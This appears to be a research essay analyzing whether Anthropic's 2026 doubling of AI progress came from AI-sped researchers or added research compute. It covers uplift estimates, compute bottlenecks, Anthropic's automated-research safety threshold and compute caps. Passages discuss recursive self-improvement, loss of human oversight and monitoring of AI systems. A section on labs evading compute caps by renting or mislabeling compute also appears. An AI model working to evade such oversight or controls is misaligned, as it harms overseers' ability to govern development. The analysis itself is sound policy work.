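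In both versions, Davidson took the doubling at Anthropic as evidence against the most extreme view of compute bottlenecks, on which more research labor barely helps unless compute speeds up too. If Tadepalli is right about what Anthropic did, the doubling is poor evidence against that view, because doubling both labor and compute makes research go twice as fast even when the two are perfect complements. Testing the view would require a lab whose researchers became much more productive while its research compute stayed on its old trend.

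### Compute that Anthropic would have bought anyway

Independent compute is compute that a lab would have added anyway, for example with higher revenue or new funding. AI gets no credit for what this compute would have achieved by itself, under either the total effect or the direct effect.

Suppose Lab X and Lab Y both work at a pace of 4, with researchers who are four times as productive as before and four times the research compute that their old trend would have given them. Lab X added its chips because untested ideas were piling up. Lab Y had raised the money for its chips before AI tools were very useful, and would have run experiments on them anyway. Without AI, Lab X would have a pace of 1 and Lab Y a pace of 1.87. AI's total effect is therefore 100% of the gain at Lab X but 71% at Lab Y, where the chips alone would have produced the other 29%.

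An outsider who knew each lab's pace, number of chips and labor uplift could not tell the two labs apart. They would also need to know why each lab added chips, or at least what it would have done otherwise. That is harder to find out than the number of chips, and even a lab's managers may not know it if they had several reasons.

If AI helped Anthropic's researchers build a better Claude, and this attracted customers whose payments bought chips, then AI induced that compute too, though by a longer route than the one Tadepalli describes. But You's figures show that Anthropic's compute spending was already growing quickly when AI could do little research, so Anthropic would probably have added much of its 2026 compute without AI's help. Only the growth above the old trend needs to be divided into induced and independent compute.

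On Tadepalli's logarithmic scale, where the order of counting doesn't matter, AI's total effect is 80% of the acceleration if AI induced all of the above-trend growth in research compute. The total effect is 62% if half of that growth would have happened anyway, and 44%, the same as the direct effect, if all of it would have. It is less than half only if more than five-sixths of that growth would have happened without AI.

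The Project Rainier data centers may account for some independent growth, because demand from AI-assisted researchers was probably not the main reason for building them. But Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from the incentive that AI created, and compute that Anthropic added in response to that incentive is induced by definition. His "less than half" is therefore a claim about the direct effect. Defending it as a claim about the total effect would require giving up his explanation of why the compute grew.

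If the 80% is a total effect, as the charitable reading assumes, METR should have counted any growth in research compute that was independent of AI among the other causes, which together make up only 20%. To do that, it would have needed at least a rough idea of how many chips Anthropic would have given its researchers without AI.

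## How much faster would AI have to make researchers?

The more research compute Anthropic added, the less AI must have sped up its researchers to double the pace of progress. If compute for experiments stayed on its old trend, AI would have had to make researchers about five times as fast, and perhaps ten times as fast by autumn 2026. If research compute rose in step with their productivity, making them two and a half times as fast would have been enough. The difference matters to forecasters because it changes their estimate of how capable today's models already are.

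### Cotra's calculation

Training compute grew no faster than before, so Cotra reasons that the whole speed-up must have come from software. Suppose a lab's models used to gain 3 points a year, 2 from software and 1 from training compute. To gain 6 points while training compute still adds 1, the lab needs 5 from software, which is 2.5 times as much as before. If software and training compute had each contributed half of the original gain, software progress would have had to triple. Cotra considers a factor of 2.5 to 3 reasonable but works with 2 to 3, because both the size of the speed-up and how much AI contributed to it are uncertain.

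Cotra gives labor and experiment compute equal weight and keeps compute on its old trend. Labor therefore has to rise by the square of the speedup in software progress, so doubling the pace takes four times the labor and tripling it takes nine times.

That is enough to reach the new pace but not to keep it up, because faster discovery also uses up the easy ideas faster. Suppose a lab has to double its research effort (labor and compute combined) every year to keep software progress steady. At twice the usual pace, it uses up a year's worth of easy ideas in six months. To hold that pace, it then needs 1.4 times as much effort as when it first sped up, on top of the usual growth. If labor has to supply all of this extra effort, the required uplift doubles from fourfold to eightfold.

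Anthropic's human workforce can't grow much faster than it used to, so Cotra concludes that the uplift from AI must keep rising just to hold progress at its new pace. Cotra estimates that the uplift required after several months of faster progress is about 10x, but stresses that it could be much higher or lower. Cotra doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

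### The same doubling with more research compute

Greenblatt's numbers give a similar result if research compute stays on trend. In his April 2026 essay for Redwood Research, he attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to software and one-third to training compute. For overall progress to double, software progress has to be 2.5 times as fast, since 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2. With his labor exponent of 0.55, that requires a labor uplift of 2.5^(1/0.55), or 5.3x.

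Tadepalli's assumption changes only the last step. If research compute rises by the same factor as labor, software progress does too, so an uplift of 2.5x is enough. The table adds two cases in between. It also gives the uplift needed for an overall pace of 1.7x. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, use METR's figures to estimate that 1.7x is the speed-up due to AI alone.

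| Research compute, compared with its old trend | Labor uplift needed for 2x overall progress | Labor uplift needed for 1.7x overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 5.3x | 3.7x |
| 1.5x | 3.8x | 2.6x |
| 2x | 3.0x | 2.1x |
| 2.5x | 2.5x | 1.7x |

These figures don't account for ideas getting harder to find, so they are too low for a lab that has been doing research faster for months.

The bottom row is hard to reconcile with the spending estimates. Even on the most favorable assumption about the cost of serving customers, Anthropic's spending on research and training reached only about twice the slower trend. Unless experiments took a growing share of that money, or became much cheaper to run, a doubling probably required an uplift of at least 3x.

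The required uplift in the top row depends heavily on Greenblatt's exponents. It falls from 5.3x to 3.7x with his alternative values of 0.7 for labor and 0.3 for compute, and rises to 21x if those two values are swapped. But if labor and compute rise together, as in Tadepalli's account, the required uplift is 2.5x for any exponents that add up to 1.

The answer still depends on how much of AI progress comes from software. If software supplied only half, doubling overall progress would take a labor uplift of 7.4x if research compute stayed on trend, or 3x if it grew in step with labor. Greenblatt's estimate of two-thirds is another informed guess, so Epoch AI's warning that some estimates of software progress could be wrong by almost a factor of ten applies to it too.

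Anthropic once thought the requirement was far higher. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the uplift it was seeing. Staff had reported an uplift of about 4x in a survey, so doubling progress would take around 40x. Greenblatt was very skeptical. By his formula, a true 40x uplift would make overall progress more than five times as fast, even if research compute stayed on its old trend. He suggested that the survey might mostly have captured a general impression, so a reported 40x could mean a much smaller true uplift.

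### What people have estimated

Estimates of AI's uplift at Anthropic in 2026 range from about 1.5x to 12x, partly because they come from different months and measure different things:

| Estimate | Date | What it measures | Labor uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | April 2026 | Speed at all work activities | 1.55x |
| Staff survey at Anthropic | Spring 2026 | Self-reported productivity | 4x |
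| Kwa | July 2026 | Speed at all work, counting only help from coding agents | about 2.5x |
| Anthropic staff, informally | Autumn 2026 | Self-reported uplift from internal models | about 12x |

Only the last figure reaches the 10x that Cotra calculated, and Cotra finds the agreement surprisingly good. But an employee who reports a 12x uplift might mean several things, and the figure fits Cotra's calculation only if the employee means serial labor acceleration, where the staff do everything 12 times faster.

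The employee might instead be thinking of how long last week's work would have taken without AI. Greenblatt calls this "current work acceleration", and it can be much larger, because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a researcher has Claude build a dashboard in an afternoon, when building it by hand would have taken a month. Nobody would have spent a month on the dashboard, so the research may hardly have moved faster.

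Another possible meaning is that AI is as useful as having 12 times as many staff. This too is worth much less than a 12-fold increase in speed. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, the AI agents people used interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. It also found that human attention limited what the agents could achieve. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Adding the agents' six hours to the employee's one therefore gives a poor estimate of labor uplift.

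Staff may also be thinking of the tasks on which AI helps most. In a survey reported in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), 59% of Anthropic staff said that such a task took a quarter of the time or less with AI. If such tasks used to fill half of someone's week and now take a quarter of the time, the same week's work takes 62.5% as long as before, an uplift of only 1.6x. The uplift could be higher if the employee uses the saved time well, or if AI helps with the rest of the job.

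People also misjudge their own speed. Kwa cites a 2025 METR study in which open-source programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Inexperience with the tools partly explains that result, and Anthropic's staff have plenty of experience. But in May, METR (2026) also criticized the staff survey in an Anthropic risk report, citing its small sample, the framing and coarseness of its questions, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

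The trend in employees' reports is better evidence than their level. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the coding uplift reported in Anthropic's employee surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. If staff exaggerated equally in both surveys, AI still became much more useful in between. The rise would be misleading only if their exaggeration grew, which could have happened if excitement about the newer models affected their answers.

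### Working backward from code

Kwa infers the uplift from the eightfold rise in merged code instead of asking people how productive they feel. Kwa's simplest calculation gives 2.83x, and Kwa finds that this figure hardly depends on whether extra code can make up for a lack of other work, such as thinking or analyzing results.

If code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers will spend less of their time coding as it gets faster. To produce eight times the code in less time, they would need to code about 23 times as fast, and the hours this frees for other work raise their uplift to 2.75x. If code can largely replace other work, they will spend most of their time coding, so they need a smaller increase in coding speed to produce the same amount of code, and their uplift is about 2.9x.

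The quality of the code matters more. AI probably speeds up routine code more than difficult code, and allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3x and 2.7x. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. If it used 1.83 times as many, a figure that Kwa takes from the 2025 study and calls sketchy, the uplift would be about 2x. Researchers may also write a lot of barely useful code, or spend too long coding because it has become more fun.

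Other errors would make Kwa's central estimate of 2.5x too low. It assumes AI helps only with coding, and a speed-up of just 1.3x on the remaining work would raise the simplest calculation from 2.83x to 3.22x. The estimate also uses data from the second quarter of 2026, while METR's guess applies to October. In August, Lifland and colleagues thought the part of coding uplift above 1x was doubling every three and a half to five months. If Kwa's broader measure grew at the same rate from mid-May to mid-October, it would have risen from 2.5x to between 4x and 5x.

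That range is too wide to settle the argument about compute. If the uplift were 2.5x, Anthropic would have needed a lot of extra research compute to double its pace of progress. If it were 5x, Anthropic would have needed almost none to reach that pace, but still some to sustain it as ideas became harder to find.

Greenblatt's estimate of 1.55x is older still, and he gave it with low confidence. He put the uplift for research engineering alone at 1.75x, and Lifland and colleagues report that he later made a private estimate of 1.7x for AI research labor as a whole. Under his formula, 1.55x speeds up overall progress by 1.18x if research compute stays on trend, or 1.37x if it rises in step. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, so METR's finding surprised even someone who had studied the question closely. Unrecognized growth in research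 compute could explain part of the gap between his forecast and METR's finding, but so could rapid improvement in the models after April.

The 12x reports fit poorly with a 12-fold increase in research compute. If researchers were 12 times as fast and had 12 times the compute for experiments, Greenblatt's formula implies that overall progress would be more than eight times as fast. New ideas becoming harder to find would reduce that speedup, but probably not to the 2x that METR found. So either the staff overestimate their uplift or Anthropic added much less compute than Tadepalli's central case predicts. Given the known problems with self-reports, both are likely to some degree.

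### Whether the acceleration compounds

Cotra expects the feedback loop between better models and faster researchers to keep strengthening. If the acceleration compounds this way, what Cotra calls a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

The argument is plausible, but it requires AI's help to grow faster than research gets harder. Davidson breaks the loop into stages: more capable models supply more research labor, which increases total research effort, which produces more capable models. Weakness at any stage could stop progress from accelerating.

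Suppose each improvement in a lab's models makes the next improvement of the same size take 30% more research effort. If the lab can increase research compute in step with labor, progress accelerates as long as each improvement makes researchers more than 30% more productive. If research compute stays fixed, Greenblatt's exponents imply that the productivity gain must exceed 61%. Ordinary growth in staff and chips would lower both thresholds. Without that growth, a 45% productivity gain from each improvement would speed up progress if compute kept pace with labor, but progress would slow down if compute stayed fixed.

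Tadepalli's account also weakens the evidence that today's models meet the higher threshold. Davidson concluded from METR's report that model improvements had produced much more research labor than expected. But if Anthropic's research compute rose in proportion to labor, a 2.5x uplift explains the doubling, and each model improvement added less labor than a 5.3x or 10x uplift would imply.

Suppose Anthropic reached a labor uplift of 2.5x and had 2.5 times the research compute its old trend would have given it. The next table compares two futures for such a lab as its models keep improving, again ignoring that ideas get harder to find.

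| Labor uplift | Software progress if research compute rises in step | Software progress if research compute stays at 2.5 times trend |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 2.5x | 2.5x |
| 5x | 5.0x | 3.7x |
| 10x | 10.0x | 5.4x |
| 20x | 20.0x | 7.8x |

Extra chips make a large difference, but even without them, each doubling of labor makes software progress 46% faster. Tadepalli's model therefore doesn't rule out Cotra's loop, but it implies that the loop is weaker for a lab that can't keep adding chips and much more expensive for one that can.

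Holding the present pace would take more compute or a further speedup of researchers by AI. In the example where research effort has to double every year, after six months at twice the usual pace the lab needed 1.4 times as much effort as its usual growth would provide. A lab that adds labor and compute together needs 1.4 times as much of each. With no additional compute, AI would have to make its researchers another 1.9 times as fast in those six months to keep progress from slowing.

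Some early forecasts don't depend on compounding. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define it roughly as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. One of their methods extends the recent pace with no further acceleration and reaches this point by the end of 2027. On Tadepalli's account, even that forecast holds only if Anthropic finds enough chips to maintain the recent pace.

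Their main model is more sensitive to the attribution. When they kept only the simulated futures in which AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026, the median arrival date was February 2027. Applying Tadepalli's 44% to a doubling on a logarithmic scale would attribute a speed-up of only about 1.36x to faster researchers. In that case, a forecaster who credited the whole 1.7x to researchers would overestimate how capable the AI already is and probably predict too early a date.

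### If chips run short

To go from 2.5 to 10 times its old trend in one year, a lab on the more compute-intensive path would have to increase research compute fourfold on top of its ordinary growth. Kwa puts ordinary compute growth at about threefold a year, so the total increase would be about twelvefold.

Anthropic's compute can grow faster than world chip production only until the leading labs use most of the available chips. After that, the labs can sustain their growth only if chip production speeds up. Epoch AI notes that companies' investment in AI was already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that speeding up the build-out further would require dramatic economic changes.

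If Greenblatt's formula is right, a compute shortage would slow the loop gradually. Researchers would keep getting faster, but more of their ideas would be waiting to be tested. If labor and compute are stronger complements than he assumes, progress would approach a ceiling however capable the automated researchers became. Davidson thinks compute is more likely to cap the speed-up at several times today's pace than to prevent one, and notes that METR's evidence does not test this view. The doubling at Anthropic is still well below such a cap.

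AI could also reduce the need for chips by choosing experiments better. If a lab's researchers test ten ideas to find one that works, an AI that discarded half of the bad ones in advance would nearly halve the number of tests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still has large gaps in its judgment about which goals to pursue. AI with those strengths tends to increase the demand for compute, because it makes experiments easier to run without making researchers much better at picking them. If its judgment catches up, Tadepalli's assumption that compute must rise in step with labor could understate what a lab can do with a fixed number of chips.

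METR found no significant bottleneck, but its finding covers only the next twelve months, and Davidson notes that METR was not confident in it. A bottleneck could still appear later, because compute that is ample for researchers working at two and a half times their old speed might be far too little at ten times.

For the most aggressive forecasts, however, twelve months is long enough to matter. If AI can replace Anthropic's researchers by late 2027, much of the acceleration Cotra describes could happen before world chip production limits the company. A chip shortage in 2028 or 2029 would then slow a lab that already had superhuman AI researchers, but would have much less effect on when it first got them.

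## What does the answer change for Anthropic's safety threshold and for compute limits?

The share of the acceleration that came from AI matters less than one might expect, both for Anthropic's safety policy and for proposals to limit research compute. The policy's threshold is met if AI plausibly caused a substantial part of a doubling, and a share of 44% would probably be enough, just as 80% would. How much a limit on research compute slows a lab depends on how much its research needs chips now, whatever sped it up in the past. In both cases, it matters more why Anthropic added chips and whether it would keep adding them.

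### The wording of the threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the current version took effect on July 8. It includes a threshold for automated research, which Anthropic can reach in either of two ways. Its models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or there could be a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, for which Anthropic sets three conditions:

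- Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities. It compares this rate both with the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research and with the fastest it has observed without them over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering". Anthropic contrasts this with "other factors, such as increased headcount, compute, or general productivity".
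- Continuing the trend must seem "likely to lead to even greater acceleration".

In Anthropic's example of a doubling, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Progress has doubled when effective compute grows 81-fold in one year, which used to take two. If training compute still only triples, algorithmic efficiency has to grow 27-fold that year, which would normally take three years.

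Anthropic revised the threshold in July to exclude a disputed case, in which AI makes progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but other obstacles keep the actual pace constant or falling. Anthropic excluded this case because it wants the threshold to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### From "not yet" to "met"

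Anthropic went from denying that it had doubled its pace to declaring the threshold met in about three months. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through successive versions of Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files with regulators before selling shares to the public. The table adds the private version of the August risk report, from Brinsa, and the estimate for Claude Opus 5.5, from Mowshowitz.

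| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | Acceleration by less than a factor of 2 |
| August | Private version of that report | Slightly below 2, but plausibly above |
| Late September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5x |
| November 2 | First amended prospectus | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
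| November 10 | Second amended prospectus | It has met the threshold |

Anthropic wrote in the private report that its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR agreed in its review that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

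Anthropic based its November 2 warning on internal estimates and expectations for future models, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026). Anthropic also told investors that it had no plan for safely letting Claude design and build later frontier models without meaningful human oversight, and was considering changes to its policy to preserve human control. Four days later, Cotra concluded from METR's main report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

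On November 10 Anthropic said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones, so it could exclude Mythos 5.2 one day and declare the threshold met the next. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not identify the future models, or say how much acceleration it expected or when.

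A good reason to let expectations count is that a benchmark trend shows a speed-up only after the research behind it is finished. On November 2, Anthropic admitted that it had once failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterward. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than past scores, and Anthropic redacted its forecasts, among other material, from METR's report.

### What Anthropic has to do

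Anthropic does not have to pause if it meets the threshold. It plans to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI-development activity, and use AI to search the logs for security threats and for suspicious behavior by employees or AI systems. It also plans to test its models' behavior and motives systematically. Its own testers should become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug-bounty programs, which pay outsiders to find them. Anthropic will report on this work, and at least one independent expert organization will review the reports.

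Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are stricter. A developer at this threshold should be able to make a strong case that even state-backed teams and malicious employees could not use its models to make a catastrophe much more likely, and that the models are unlikely to cause one on their own. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting these standards unilaterally.

Anthropic does commit to delaying development in some circumstances. If it has a "highly capable" model, or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make similar arguments, it will also delay where necessary to match their safety. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information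 to know whether these circumstances apply.

A highly capable model is one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold for automated research. This definition is an awkward fit for acceleration, because the pace of progress is a property of a company rather than of a single model. Anthropic based its determination on future models, so it isn't clear that any existing model counts as highly capable.

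### Where induced compute fits

Anthropic lists compute among the "other factors" without distinguishing chips it would have bought anyway from chips it added because of AI. Someone applying the policy therefore has to decide whether to count AI's total effect or only its direct effect. Lorica raises a broader version of this problem for regulators, who would have to decide what counts as AI-driven self-improvement.

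Whether induced compute counts as AI's effect probably makes no difference to the attribution condition. AI's share is 80% if it counts (METR's figure) and 44% if it doesn't (Tadepalli's), and 44% is still a substantial part of a doubling. Anthropic gives no minimum percentage and requires only that the attribution be plausible. Seriously doubting it would require assumptions less favorable to AI, such as a labor exponent of 0.3, which reduces AI's share to 24%.

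The choice matters more for the condition about pace, because Anthropic has to estimate how fast it would be progressing without AI's help, which depends on how many research chips it would have. That number would exclude any chips it acquired only because of AI. The table applies METR's and Tadepalli's percentages, on a logarithmic scale, to a lab that has doubled its old pace.

| Would the lab have added the chips without AI? | Pace without AI, compared with the old pace | Actual pace, compared with the pace without AI | Pace needed to double the pace without AI |
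|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1.15x | 1.74x | 2.3x the old pace |
| Yes | 1.47x | 1.36x | 2.9x the old pace |

In both cases, the lab's pace is less than twice what it would have been without AI. On these numbers, METR's estimate for October does not meet the policy's full test, and Anthropic would have needed to expect further acceleration, as it said it did. Cotra's summary of the condition mentions only the fastest pace observed before AI contributed much, which may help explain why Cotra thought the threshold had already been crossed.

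In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, although it thought AI had become a key factor in sustaining it. If that faster pace lasted for three generations of models without significant help from AI, the threshold would become twice that pace. For example, if people alone had raised the pace by 30%, the threshold would be 2.6 times the old pace.

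Induced compute, meaning chips Anthropic buys because its AI has improved, should count toward the threshold as long as the lab can keep buying more. If those chips help produce still better AI, they are part of the feedback loop that the threshold is supposed to detect. Dangerous capabilities would arrive just as soon as if the same speedup had needed no extra chips. Compute from a one-time funding round is different, because nothing about the AI makes another such increase likely.

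### What a cap on research compute would do

In Greenblatt's formula, halving a lab's research compute multiplies the pace of software progress by 0.5^0.45, or 0.73. The lab slows down by 27% whatever caused its earlier acceleration. Tadepalli concludes that his result favors regulations that restrict research compute. The reasoning is appealing, because limiting chips should undo much of the acceleration if chips caused much of it, but Greenblatt's formula doesn't support it.

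Halving a lab's research compute would slow its research by the same percentage whether the lab had sped up because AI made its researchers faster or only because it bought more chips. The size of the loss depends on the exponent for compute. If that exponent is about 0.45, the lab would lose 27% of its current pace, and this was just as good an argument for a compute cap before METR investigated Anthropic.

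| Exponent for research compute | Slowdown in software progress if research compute is halved | Effect of doubling labor if research compute is frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19% | 1.62x |
| 0.45 | 27% | 1.46x |
| 0.5 | 29% | 1.41x |
| 0.7 | 38% | 1.23x |

How much halving compute slows research doesn't depend much on how easily labor can replace compute. If compute's initial importance is held at 0.45, research slows by 24% with an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, the higher of Whitfill and Wu's estimates, and by 31% with an elasticity of 0.5. Halving compute halves the pace of research only in the extreme case where labor and compute are perfect complements.

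Tadepalli's account of incentives supports a cap better than his percentages do. If a lab wants more chips whenever AI makes its researchers more productive, freezing its research compute prevents those purchases. A further doubling of labor would then raise the pace of software progress 1.46-fold instead of twofold, a loss of 27%. The loss would be smaller for a lab facing rising costs, because it would have bought fewer chips anyway. If the marginal cost of compute rose by half with each doubling, the pace would have risen only 1.70-fold without the freeze, so the freeze would reduce the pace by 14%. The effect of a freeze thus depends on what the lab would otherwise have bought, and the causes of the past acceleration are only a rough guide to that.

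A freeze also stops the ordinary growth of research compute. If that compute normally triples every year, a lab under a one-year freeze ends the year with software progress 39% slower than it would have been. If AI would have led the lab to double its compute on top of that, progress is 55% slower. The lab may still accelerate if AI makes its researchers productive enough. But in the earlier example, research effort must double every year to hold the pace, so with compute frozen, labor would have to rise 3.5-fold in a year to keep progress from slowing.

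Capping training compute works differently, because the amount of research compute affects the pace of software progress, whereas training compute adds to progress mainly by growing. In Anthropic's example of threefold yearly growth, halving training compute once would set a lab back by about seven and a half months of that growth. If the overall pace of progress had doubled, freezing training compute would reduce it to 1.5 times the old pace, assuming software progress continued unchanged. The lab could also move chips it could no longer use for training into experiments, which would speed up its software progress. A regulator who wanted to slow overall progress would therefore have to limit both uses of compute or the total amount.

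### Ways around a cap

A lab under a compute cap could try to run its experiments elsewhere, either on rented chips or through a partner company. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute is probably outside the frontier labs, so there are plenty of other chips to rent. A thousand small experiments spread over several data centers would be easier to hide than a large training run, which needs many connected chips for a long time, because they would look much more like ordinary business. Requiring cloud companies to report their customers' use would help, but the companies would have to know what each job was for.

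The lab could also relabel its research. It might record a new training method as routine product maintenance, and many reinforcement-learning experiments look like ordinary use of a model. If a lab had to halve its research compute but hid a quarter of the original amount under another label, its software progress would slow by 12% instead of 27%. Dean and Larsen's proposed log of chip-hours would make this harder if auditors could inspect a sample of the jobs and not just their labels.

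Regulators could close part of this loophole by capping all of a lab's compute except what serves customers. The cap would cover the chips running AI agents for the lab's staff, so it would reduce labor as well as experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, halving both labor and experiment compute halves the pace of research. If the cap halved compute but people still did part of the work, labor would fall by less than half, and research would slow by between 27% and 50%. The cap would also restrict safety research and the monitoring that Anthropic plans to do with AI. Regulators could exempt both, but labs could then mislabel other work as exempt.

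More efficient experiments would weaken a cap even if everyone complied with it. If researchers learned to get the same answer from half as many chips, they would cancel the effect of halving their compute. This would take less than eight months if experiments became more efficient as fast as algorithms improve in Anthropic's example, which is threefold a year. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap to maintain its effect. But experiments may also need to grow with the models they inform, in which case a fixed cap would become stricter over time. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

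### Disclosures that could separate the explanations

In *Measuring AI R&amp;D Automation* (March 2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed measures for tracking how far companies have automated their AI research. The most useful one for testing Tadepalli's argument is how a company divides its compute among its uses, which they consider relatively straightforward for companies to track. If Anthropic's research compute stayed on its old trend after October 2025, Tadepalli's account of the acceleration is wrong. OpenAI has disclosed the total power capacity of its data centers, from which Epoch AI estimated its compute at about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, but a total like this doesn't show how much compute goes to research.

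Chan and colleagues also recommend tracking researcher headcount and capital's share of R&D spending. At an AI lab, that capital is mostly compute. In Tadepalli's central case, capital's share should rise sharply. If it started at 45%, a 2.5-fold increase in research compute with no change in the wage bill would raise it to 67%. But higher pay could hide the rise, and spending on final training runs or AI agents could produce a similar one, so the share is useful only alongside a detailed breakdown of compute.

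Experiments that randomly assign work to people with and without AI could measure labor uplift more reliably than staff surveys. An uplift near five would suggest that Anthropic had added little research compute, while an uplift near two and a half would suggest that it had added a lot. Chan and colleagues warn that such trials take much more effort than other measures. The trials would also have to cover all research work, not just coding. Records of how researchers spend their time, another proposed measure, could help cover the work that coding trials miss and show whether people increasingly wait for chips.

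These data would show how much research compute grew, but not whether AI caused the growth. To determine that, someone would have to see when Anthropic ordered the chips and what reasons its teams gave for moving them to experiments. Companies are unlikely to publish such records, but Chan and colleagues suggest sharing sensitive measures with auditors or reporting them confidentially to governments, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Such totals would be a poor test of Tadepalli's claim because they could hide one lab's faster growth. If a lab with a fifth of all research compute expanded fivefold while the others tripled theirs, the total would grow 3.4-fold, only slightly more than if every lab had tripled.

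Another route is the risk report that Anthropic publishes every three to six months under its own policy. The next one is due by February 2027. External reviewers receive a version redacted only where the law or Anthropic's legal rights require it, and they can publish their disagreements but not confidential details. If Anthropic includes the history of its compute allocation, the reviewers could state whether research compute grew faster than its earlier trend and whether Anthropic counts the increase as an effect of AI, without revealing how many chips Anthropic has.
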